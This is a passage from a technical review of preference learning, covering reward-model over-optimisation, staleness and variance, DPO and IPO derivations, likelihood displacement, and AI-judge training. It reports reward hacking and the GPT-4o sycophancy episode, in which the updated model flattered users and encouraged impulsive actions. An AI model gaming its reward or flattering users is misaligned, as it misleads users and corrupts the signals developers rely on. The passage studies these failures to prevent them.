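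Larger reward models held up better under optimisation. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but training on 8,000 different comparisons gave much better results. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

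This experiment is good evidence that training turns a reward model's errors into behaviour. Its main weakness is the gold judge, which is a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies. If the proxies share some of its mistakes, the gap between a reward model and real people could be larger than the gap in the experiment. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may stop applying if a policy becomes capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately.

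### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat training as a choice among answers whose true qualities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the average gain $\Delta$ is limited by

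$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1%, then 30,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and moving the policy beyond a KL divergence of about 6.4 can't raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit on the gain by only 17%, to 4.2, and the useful KL divergence to 8.7.

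To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that each proxy reached grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and this held when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. For the smallest proxies, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and no people took part.

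The bound also holds for a method that uses the comparisons directly, without fitting a reward model. Part of the limit on safe optimisation therefore comes from how little information the comparisons contain, and would remain without a reward model. DPO shows a similar rise and fall, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fits the curve used for RL to DPO's results.

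### Staleness

Reward models also become less accurate as the policy's answers drift away from their training data. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* how large this effect can be even before training changes the policy. They used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold judge. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy they were about to train, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, and other models' answers from the UltraFeedback dataset.

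| Prompts paired with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |

A developer who tested these models only on UltraFeedback would choose the first one, which is the worst at judging the policy's answers. Reward models like this, with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own, trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A mixture was a good compromise. When 75% of the prompts used the policy's answers, the reward model was almost as accurate on those answers as one trained only on them, and 10 points more accurate on UltraFeedback.

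### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The last column of the table shows reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the answers that the policy is likely to write. Accuracy doesn't measure this. Suppose the policy writes three answers to a prompt, and the reward model gives them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The order may be right, but reinforcement learning works from the differences between the scores, and these are so small that the policy barely changes. The policy would learn the same order much faster from scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

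Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by eight therefore doubles this minimum time. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't help in their comparison, because they put all the reward models on the same overall scale. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if its scores differ widely only for answers that the policy hardly ever writes.

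In a test of this, compressing the gold judge's scores without changing their order produced a reward model with 100% accuracy but a variance of only 0.111. It improved the policy's gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy even raised the gold score more than training on the gold score itself, which had a variance of 0.256. After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

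These correlations come from six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy shouldn't be taken as a general rule. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, because the gold score levels off sooner with a proxy and may then fall. High variance can also speed up training in the wrong direction. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, this didn't help the gold score. The best reward model also differed between policies, which a single leaderboard can't show.

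### Testing reward models by the policies they produce

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which measurements of a reward model predict how people judge the policy trained with it. They built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) from 16,038 human choices on Chatbot Arena, plus questions whose answers a program can check. They then trained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different popular reward model. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the answer the reward model scored highest with a lower-ranked one, and used DPO to train the policy on those pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models, without knowing which was which.

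| Reward model | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| *None (starting model)* | *1178* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that people could detect. One of them was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average on RM-Bench. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, came last, although the bottom four scores are too close to rank.

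The best predictor was simple accuracy on PPE's human choices, which correlated at 0.77 with the Arena scores. This rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area, so a good average isn't enough. A reward model's ability to rank 20 chatbots correctly overall barely predicted the Arena scores, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

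The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues found it by comparing many measurements. It also doesn't conflict with the findings on reward variance, because DPO uses only which answer scored higher, not by how much. And because the answers all came from the starting model, the policy had little opportunity to move towards answers that the reward model scored unreliably. Accuracy may be a weaker predictor when the policy keeps generating new answers during training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained creative-writing policies this way, and the type of generative reward model with higher accuracy on fixed pairs usually produced the worse policy.

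### The GPT-4o episode

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

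None of OpenAI's tests before launch measured sycophancy, and nobody had explicitly flagged it. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's accounts don't establish that the episode was a failure of reward models, though people often cite it as one. OpenAI mentions reward signals but doesn't say whether a reward model turned the thumbs data into scores. It does say that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the users in the trial liked the result. Even a reward model that predicted those clicks perfectly would have taught some flattery. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said that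 including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

The weighting of the signals also contributed to the problem, since the primary signal had kept sycophancy down until the other changes weakened its influence. A learned reward model may still have exaggerated how much users like agreement, but neither account compares its scores with the users' choices.

### Remedies

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had only the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but no higher gold score. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings. Early stopping is still useful if the developer knows when to stop, which requires human ratings of the policy during training or a reliable estimate of how much optimisation the data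 can support.

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by using the lowest one, so that a bad answer scores well only if every model overrates it. This works best if the models make different mistakes. Those that share a base model or a dataset may all overrate the same answers. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which such ensembles reduce over-optimisation, including a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Razin and colleagues suggest that combining scores also helps by making very low variance less likely.

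Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model deals with staleness directly. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their RL curve. If a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

A single round gains $\beta d$ at the distance where it peaks, so covering the same distance in two rounds would give 1.7 times that gain, and in four rounds 2.4 times. These figures are optimistic because they assume that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The formula must also fail if the rounds become too short.

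Each round also needs new labels from people, which is the method's main cost. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that these labels help in two ways, since reward models trained on more of the policy's own answers had both higher accuracy on those answers and higher variance. But retraining can only bring the reward model closer to the feedback it receives. More rounds of thumbs-up data would have made OpenAI's reward model better at predicting which answers users gave a thumbs-up, including flattering ones.

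## Does training directly on preferences avoid the distortion?

The critics' fourth premise is that training directly on comparisons stays closer to people's preferences than training through a reward model. DPO removes one source of error because it has no separate reward model that could become outdated as the policy changes or that the policy could exploit. But it starts from the same objective as RLHF, and its derivation makes the policy itself a reward model.

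### Deriving the loss

For one prompt $x$, the KL-penalised objective is the average, over the policy's answers, of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. To find the best policy for a given reward, multiply each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

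$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Writing the reward in terms of $\pi_r$ turns the whole objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$$

The policy has no effect on $Z(x)$, and the KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$.

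Suppose there are only three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. Multiplying each probability by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$ gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing these by their sum, 2.79, gives the best policy's probabilities of 17.9%, 29.2% and 52.9%.

RLHF goes from the reward to this policy by reinforcement learning. DPO goes the other way and solves the equation for the reward:

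$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, the first term is −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each value is 1.03 below the true reward because $\log 2.79 = 1.03$. The gaps between consecutive values are still exactly 1, so someone who knew only the probabilities before and after training could work out the reward, apart from a constant.

For a real language model, computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up a term for every answer it could possibly write. DPO never has to do this. People compare answers to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes their difference. The loss for a recorded choice is then

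$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the policy's log-probability ratio as the score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution loses nothing in principle, because every reward function is the implicit reward of some policy, apart from a constant for each prompt.

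The derivation of DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model to go from rewards to choices, and no later step tests or corrects that model. Rafailov and colleagues also give a version for rankings of several answers, but it still assumes one hidden score per answer. DPO therefore has the same distortion ratio as RLHF when raters disagree.

### When the two methods agree

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution. To reach the same policy, they need unlimited comparisons, training that finds the best fit, a reward model that can represent the true reward, and a policy that can represent the optimal one. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) still assume unlimited data but analyse what happens when the reward model or the policy can't represent its target. They judge each policy by the KL-penalised objective with the true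 reward.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimal policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Depends on the case |

If the reward model is expressive enough but the policy network isn't, RLHF still learns the right reward and then finds the best policy that the network can represent. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts people's choices, and that policy may be worse. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's own answers doesn't always close this gap.

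If the reward model is too weak but the policy is not, RLHF trains the policy towards the wrong goal, and DPO avoids the mistake. The critics have this case in mind. But Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder job. A reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy chooses one token at a time, so its probability for the first word must already reflect how good the answers that begin with that word are likely to be. A small reward model can therefore be good enough when a policy of the same size would not be, so the fact that InstructGPT's reward model was much smaller than its largest policy doesn't show that the reward model was too weak.

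They tested this on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, with an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the weak policy, and a version of DPO that gathers new comparisons during training did better with the weak reward model. DPO also did better when both were weak, probably because this reward model was very weak. These results agree with the theory, but an experiment on one small model can't show which row of the table describes large models.

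Shi and colleagues expect DPO to need more comparisons than a reward model when data is limited. They construct a task with two-token answers in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model can reach an error of about $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least about $d/n$. If 205 of 4,096 features (5%) matter, DPO needs roughly 2.4 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

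This proof has limited practical use. The lower bound for DPO applies only from about $d^2$ comparisons, or nearly 17 million in this example. The reward-model result also requires an estimator that limits how many features it may use, which is generally impractical to compute. For an estimator that developers could run, the proven error bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and with 17 million comparisons it is no better than DPO's lower bound. The experiments are better evidence. Shi and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which answer was better or safer, and the scalar reward model came out ahead as the number of comparisons fell.

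### A lower loss and a less likely answer

The DPO loss depends on how far training changes the odds between two answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, with a probability of 0.10 for both the chosen and the rejected answer. Both implicit rewards are zero, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. After some training, the chosen answer's probability is 0.08 and the rejected answer's is 0.02. The implicit rewards are now

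$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.08}{0.10} = -0.022 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.10} = -0.161$$

The gap is 0.139, the predicted chance of the recorded choice is 53.5%, and the loss has dropped to 0.626. But the policy now produces the preferred answer less often than before. In total, 0.10 of probability has moved from the two answers to answers that nobody compared, and the quality of those answers doesn't affect the loss.

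Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. To find out where the probability goes, they used prompts that ask a model to say in one word whether it agrees with a statement. They first trained each model to give the preferred word, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

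| Model | Training pair | Preferred word's probability | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other forms of "no", "Yes" |

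The first row is harmless because " yes" with a space in front means the same as "Yes". In the other rows, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning. IPO, the alternative to DPO that drops the Bradley–Terry assumption, gave similar results.

This happens because each word has a direction in the model's internal space, and DPO pushes the model's state towards the preferred word's direction and away from the rejected word's. Other words become more likely if their directions line up with the preferred word's direction minus the rejected word's. In a simplified example, the words lie on a single scale of agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is −1 − (−2) = +1, so training pushes the model towards "Yes".

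The same thing can happen with whole answers. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, without having to balance refusals against helpfulness. They sampled two answers to each request from the model being trained and labelled refusals as better. Both answers were refusals for over 70% of the requests, and in those cases a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on new requests.

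The drop depends on which pairs the model trains on. Razin and colleagues developed a score for how similar the two answers in a pair are in the model's internal representations. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores always produced larger drops in the preferred answers' probability, while overlap in wording didn't predict the drops. When they kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answer's probability also prevented the drop, but improved refusals less.

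Displacement does no obvious harm in much ordinary training. DPO has improved many models' ability to follow instructions, and Razin and colleagues conclude that displacement may often be benign in that setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that summaries improved at first as the preferred answers' probability fell, and got worse only when it fell further.

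In reinforcement learning, the reward model would score harmful answers as the policy began to write them, a safeguard that DPO lacks. This helps only if the reward model gives those answers low scores, which it might not have learned to do if it was trained mostly on pairs of refusals.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO might avoid over-optimisation because it has no separate score to exploit. The same work tested this in 2024 by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. It used three direct methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC, which has another loss on pairs), each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset, and these comparisons served as the measure of true quality.

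All three methods showed the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found with their gold judge. With a low $\beta$, which lets the policy move further, the summaries were usually best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The decline began before the model had seen any example twice, so repetition can't be the cause. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest held up better, especially with IPO.

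Length was part of the problem. The implicit reward tracked length more closely in the smaller models and when the KL budget was tight. But correcting for length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so the policies must have been exploiting other features too.

The paper illustrates this with three possible answers. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody compares the third with anything. If the reference model gave the first two equal probabilities, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy does the same. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% therefore minimize the loss, but so do 5%, 5% and 90%. Any preference dataset leaves out nearly every answer the policy could write, so the policy can drift a long way without increasing the loss.

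A scalar reward model fitted to these two votes would have just as little information about the third answer. If it happened to score that answer highly, RLHF would move the policy toward it, but the KL penalty would count against the move because RLHF measures it on the answers the policy writes. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the answers in the dataset. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, points out that DPO's KL constraint therefore holds at the ideal solution but doesn't restrain the policy during training before it gets there.

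Song and colleagues showed theoretically that, to guarantee the optimal policy, DPO needs comparisons that cover the answers of every policy it might arrive at, while online reinforcement learning needs comparisons that cover only the optimal policy's answers. A developer who reuses a public dataset of other models' answers may meet neither condition, but DPO's is much harder to meet.

### How well implicit rewards generalise

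A DPO-trained policy and a scalar reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss, differing only in how they produce the score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two this way in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. Starting from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they trained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback three times and checked which ranked new pairs more accurately.

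The scalar models usually did better on new UltraFeedback pairs and on pairs the researchers had paraphrased or translated. The implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code. This may help explain why DPO beat scalar reward models on RM-Bench, which includes mathematics and code.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit reward's heavier reliance on specific tokens. A scalar reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. The implicit reward adds up the log-probability ratios of the individual tokens. Raising it for "It's safe to eat" may barely raise it for "You can eat it without any risk", and may even lower it. A policy trained this way can learn to favor the wording of the preferred answer without learning enough about why that answer was preferred.

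They also rule out a popular explanation, that implicit rewards are worse because the model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. Although its policy couldn't write a single correct route, the implicit reward picked the correct one in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the scalar model.

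Another problem for DPO is that the implicit reward can rank answers almost perfectly while the policy, which is what developers want, remains useless at the task. In the summarisation experiments, too, the accuracy of the implicit reward barely predicted the quality of the summaries once model size was held fixed.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested whether an explicit reward model improves the policy. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold judge to label Anthropic's hh-rlhf pairs, then trained Pythia models on the labels. Ordinary DPO used the fixed pairs. Iterative DPO fitted a scalar reward model to the same pairs, used it to pick the best and worst of the policy's new answers, and ran DPO on those, for three rounds.

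They also proposed DP3O, a method in between. It fits the same scalar reward model but generates no new answers. The policy learns from a mixture of the original labels and the reward model's probabilities, so a close call might count as a 55% win rather than a certain one. The table shows each method's win rate according to the gold judge, averaged over comparisons with the starting model's answers and with the dataset's preferred answers. It includes runs in which the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels.

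| Method | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Hours, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 |

With clean labels, adding a reward model helped even when the policy saw no new answers and the raters supplied no new information. Part of the advantage came from using a scalar model, since taking the probabilities from an implicit reward gave worse results. New answers evidently helped as well, because DP3O was nearly five points behind iterative DPO, although Zhang and colleagues call the two comparable.

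The last column of win rates supports the critics. With 45% of the labels flipped, the reward model was poor, and each round of training against it made the policy worse. DPO on the same labels left the win rate close to where it had started. The reward model amplified the errors in its data, as the critics' second premise predicts.

In general, though, a scalar reward model may be less sensitive to bad labels than DPO is. Zhang and colleagues gave both models randomly flipped labels to memorise. DPO's implicit reward memorised them completely, while the scalar model did no better than guessing. They think this is because the implicit reward can adjust a separate set of weights for every token in the vocabulary, while the scalar model has only one set for its score.

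The design favours the scalar reward model somewhat, because the gold judge is also a Bradley–Terry reward model. The advantage could shrink when real preferences don't fit that form. It was already smaller with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, DP3O's length-corrected win rate was 17.6% against DPO's 15.1% for Mistral-7B, and 19.3% against 18.2% for Llama-3-8B. The two methods scored the same on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark.

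### DPO against PPO

The strongest argument for DPO is practical. It needs fewer models, requires no new answers during training, and has few settings to tune. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that it is much less complex than RLHF and more stable in training. A small team may get a better policy from DPO than from a theoretically stronger method that it can't get to run properly.

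In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO got a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence. It also did better than PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model. PPO lost that comparison because it was worse at optimising the true reward, which a weak reward model can't explain, although Shi and colleagues cite the experiment as a case of DPO winning because the reward model was weak.

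In a test with 6-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. People who compared the two directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. However, the PPO baselines may have been weak. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model and couldn't find a prompt or sampling temperature with which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model.

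Later comparisons have favored PPO more. Shi and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who found that RLHF with a perfect reward signal did better than DPO on safety and programming tasks, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which found that PPO could beat DPO when it had a good reward model. Raheja and Pochhi add that PPO tends to do better when the preference data lack variety, as the coverage result would predict. Because a perfect reward signal has no distortion, Xu and colleagues' result shows how well reinforcement learning can work, but not that learned reward models are faithful. These comparisons suggest that PPO beats DPO when it is run well with a good reward model, and that DPO is the safer choice when the PPO training or the reward model is in doubt.

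### Limiting the gap with IPO

DPO assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which can match a unanimous preference only with an infinite gap in score. If every rater prefers one answer, the DPO loss therefore keeps pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is common in practice because most datasets have one judgement per pair, so every preference looks unanimous. Some variants of DPO change its assumptions about choices.

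IPO replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error. In the form that Raheja and Pochhi give, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - 1\right)^2$$

The loss is lowest when the gap between the implicit rewards is 1, and it rises if the gap gets wider. If several people judge the pair and a share $p$ of them prefer the first answer, the gap that minimizes the average loss is $2p - 1$. Under DPO, that gap is $\log[p/(1-p)]$.

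| Share who prefer the first answer | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |

The limit helps in practice. In the summarisation experiments, IPO moved the policy less than DPO did at the same $\beta$ and was less prone to over-optimisation. But the limit can also hold back useful learning. On the AlpacaEval 2 test, Zhang and colleagues measured length-corrected win rates of 11.8% for IPO and 15.1% for DPO with Mistral-7B, and 14.4% for IPO and 18.2% for DPO with Llama-3-8B. IPO also does not solve the problem of raters who disagree.

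### Which distortions remain

DPO keeps the distortion that comes from merging many people's preferences into one score, so it serves the 19% of users who need an allergen list no better than a reward model does.

Training directly on preferences also doesn't solve the problem of learning the wrong feature when the records don't separate, say, length from detail. The scalar reward model works better with new wording and small datasets, and the implicit reward from direct training sometimes works better with new subjects, so neither is more faithful in every case.

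DPO removes some of the distortion that comes from the base model's values, because there is no separate reward model to introduce them. This could matter to a developer whose reward model comes from a different model family than the policy. But the policy still keeps the values of the model it was trained from wherever the comparisons don't counteract them.

DPO most affects the distortion that arises when optimisation magnifies small errors, because it removes the search for answers that a fixed reward model overrates. But a DPO policy can still drift towards answers that nobody compared, and the drift is harder to notice. In RLHF, a developer can compare the rising reward with human ratings and see where they diverge. In DPO, the loss can fall and the implicit reward can rank pairs correctly while the policy gets worse, so the developer needs people to judge the policy's answers throughout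 training, as RLHF also requires for early stopping.

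## The case for an instruction-tuned judge, tested against reward models

The critics' other alternative is to have an instruction-tuned language model judge the answers. They argue that developers don't have to fit the judge to comparisons, which removes a source of error, and that the judge doesn't become outdated as the policy changes. They add that anyone can read and edit the criteria in its prompt, and that it can write out reasons for people to check. They also argue that it should cope better than a reward model with prompts unlike those in the preference data, because it has learned from text on almost every subject.

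A judge with all these advantages could still apply a different standard from the people it replaces. The most useful experiments therefore compare the choices of a judge and a reward model with people's choices, or train one policy with the judge and another with the reward model.

### Direct RLAIF

Lee and colleagues introduced training a policy directly on a judge's grades, without a reward model. To grade summaries of Reddit posts, they tell the judge that it is an expert rater and ask for a score from 1 to 10, "with 1 being awful and 10 being a perfect SUMMARY". The post and the summary follow, and the prompt ends with "SCORE:", so the next token should be the grade. For chatbot answers, they use a similar prompt to ask about helpfulness and honesty.

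The reward is the average of the ten possible grades, weighted by the judge's probability for each, with the probabilities rescaled to sum to 1:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the conversion to the final scale of −1 to 1 is linear, an average grade of 8.1 becomes 0.58 and 8.3 becomes 0.62. The policy can therefore still receive a slightly higher reward for the better answer, even if the judge would have written "8" for both.

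The judge and the policy were both versions of PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model. On the chatbot task they were exactly the same model, so the policy learned from its own grades. People then compared each trained policy's answers with its answers before reinforcement learning. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, which raters tend to like, so Lee and colleagues also estimated win rates at equal length.

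| Source of the reward | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to people's comparisons | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| Reward model fitted to a large judge's comparisons | 71% | 59% | 63% |
| Reward model fitted to the small judge's comparisons | 68% | 59% | Not tested |
| The small judge's grades, with no reward model | 74% | 65% | 66% |

The policies in the last two rows were trained with the same judge. When people compared their summaries side by side, they chose the one from the policy trained directly on the judge's grades 60% of the time (56% at equal length). Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model can lose some of the judge's preferences and become outdated, and that training directly on the grades avoids both problems.

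But the judge's task also differed between the two methods. To produce training data for the reward model, PaLM 2 XS compared pairs of summaries, and it did this poorly. On 56% of pairs, it picked the same position after the summaries were swapped. Even on pairs where the human raters were confident, it agreed with them only 62.7% of the time. In direct RLAIF, the judge graded one summary at a time, which avoids the problem of order, so direct RLAIF may have won partly because the judge's task was easier.

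The experiment also didn't compare direct RLAIF with RLHF side by side. Their win rates against the starting policy are close. That is impressive for a small judge, since RLHF's reward model for summaries was trained on 92,000 human comparisons, but it is weaker evidence that the reward model was doing harm.

### What fitting adds

Fitting a reward model to human comparisons can introduce errors, but it also teaches the model what a particular group of raters wants. On helpfulness, Lee and colleagues' large judge agreed with people 69.1% of the time with its best prompt. A reward model built on the much smaller PaLM 2 XS and fitted to people's comparisons agreed 76.0% of the time. The two figures come from different samples of the same dataset, but the gap of about seven points is probably too large to be explained by sampling.

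The gap disappeared in the trained policies, where people liked the helpful answers from RLHF and from the version with AI labels about equally. On harmlessness, the reward model fitted to the judge's labels was slightly less accurate than the one fitted to people's (69.7% against 72.1%), yet the policy trained with it gave harmless answers 88% of the time, compared with 76% for RLHF. This is possibly because some of the recorded human choices were careless, so a judge could disagree with them and still be right. These policies all learned through a reward model, so the result supports using AI labels more than it supports removing the reward model.

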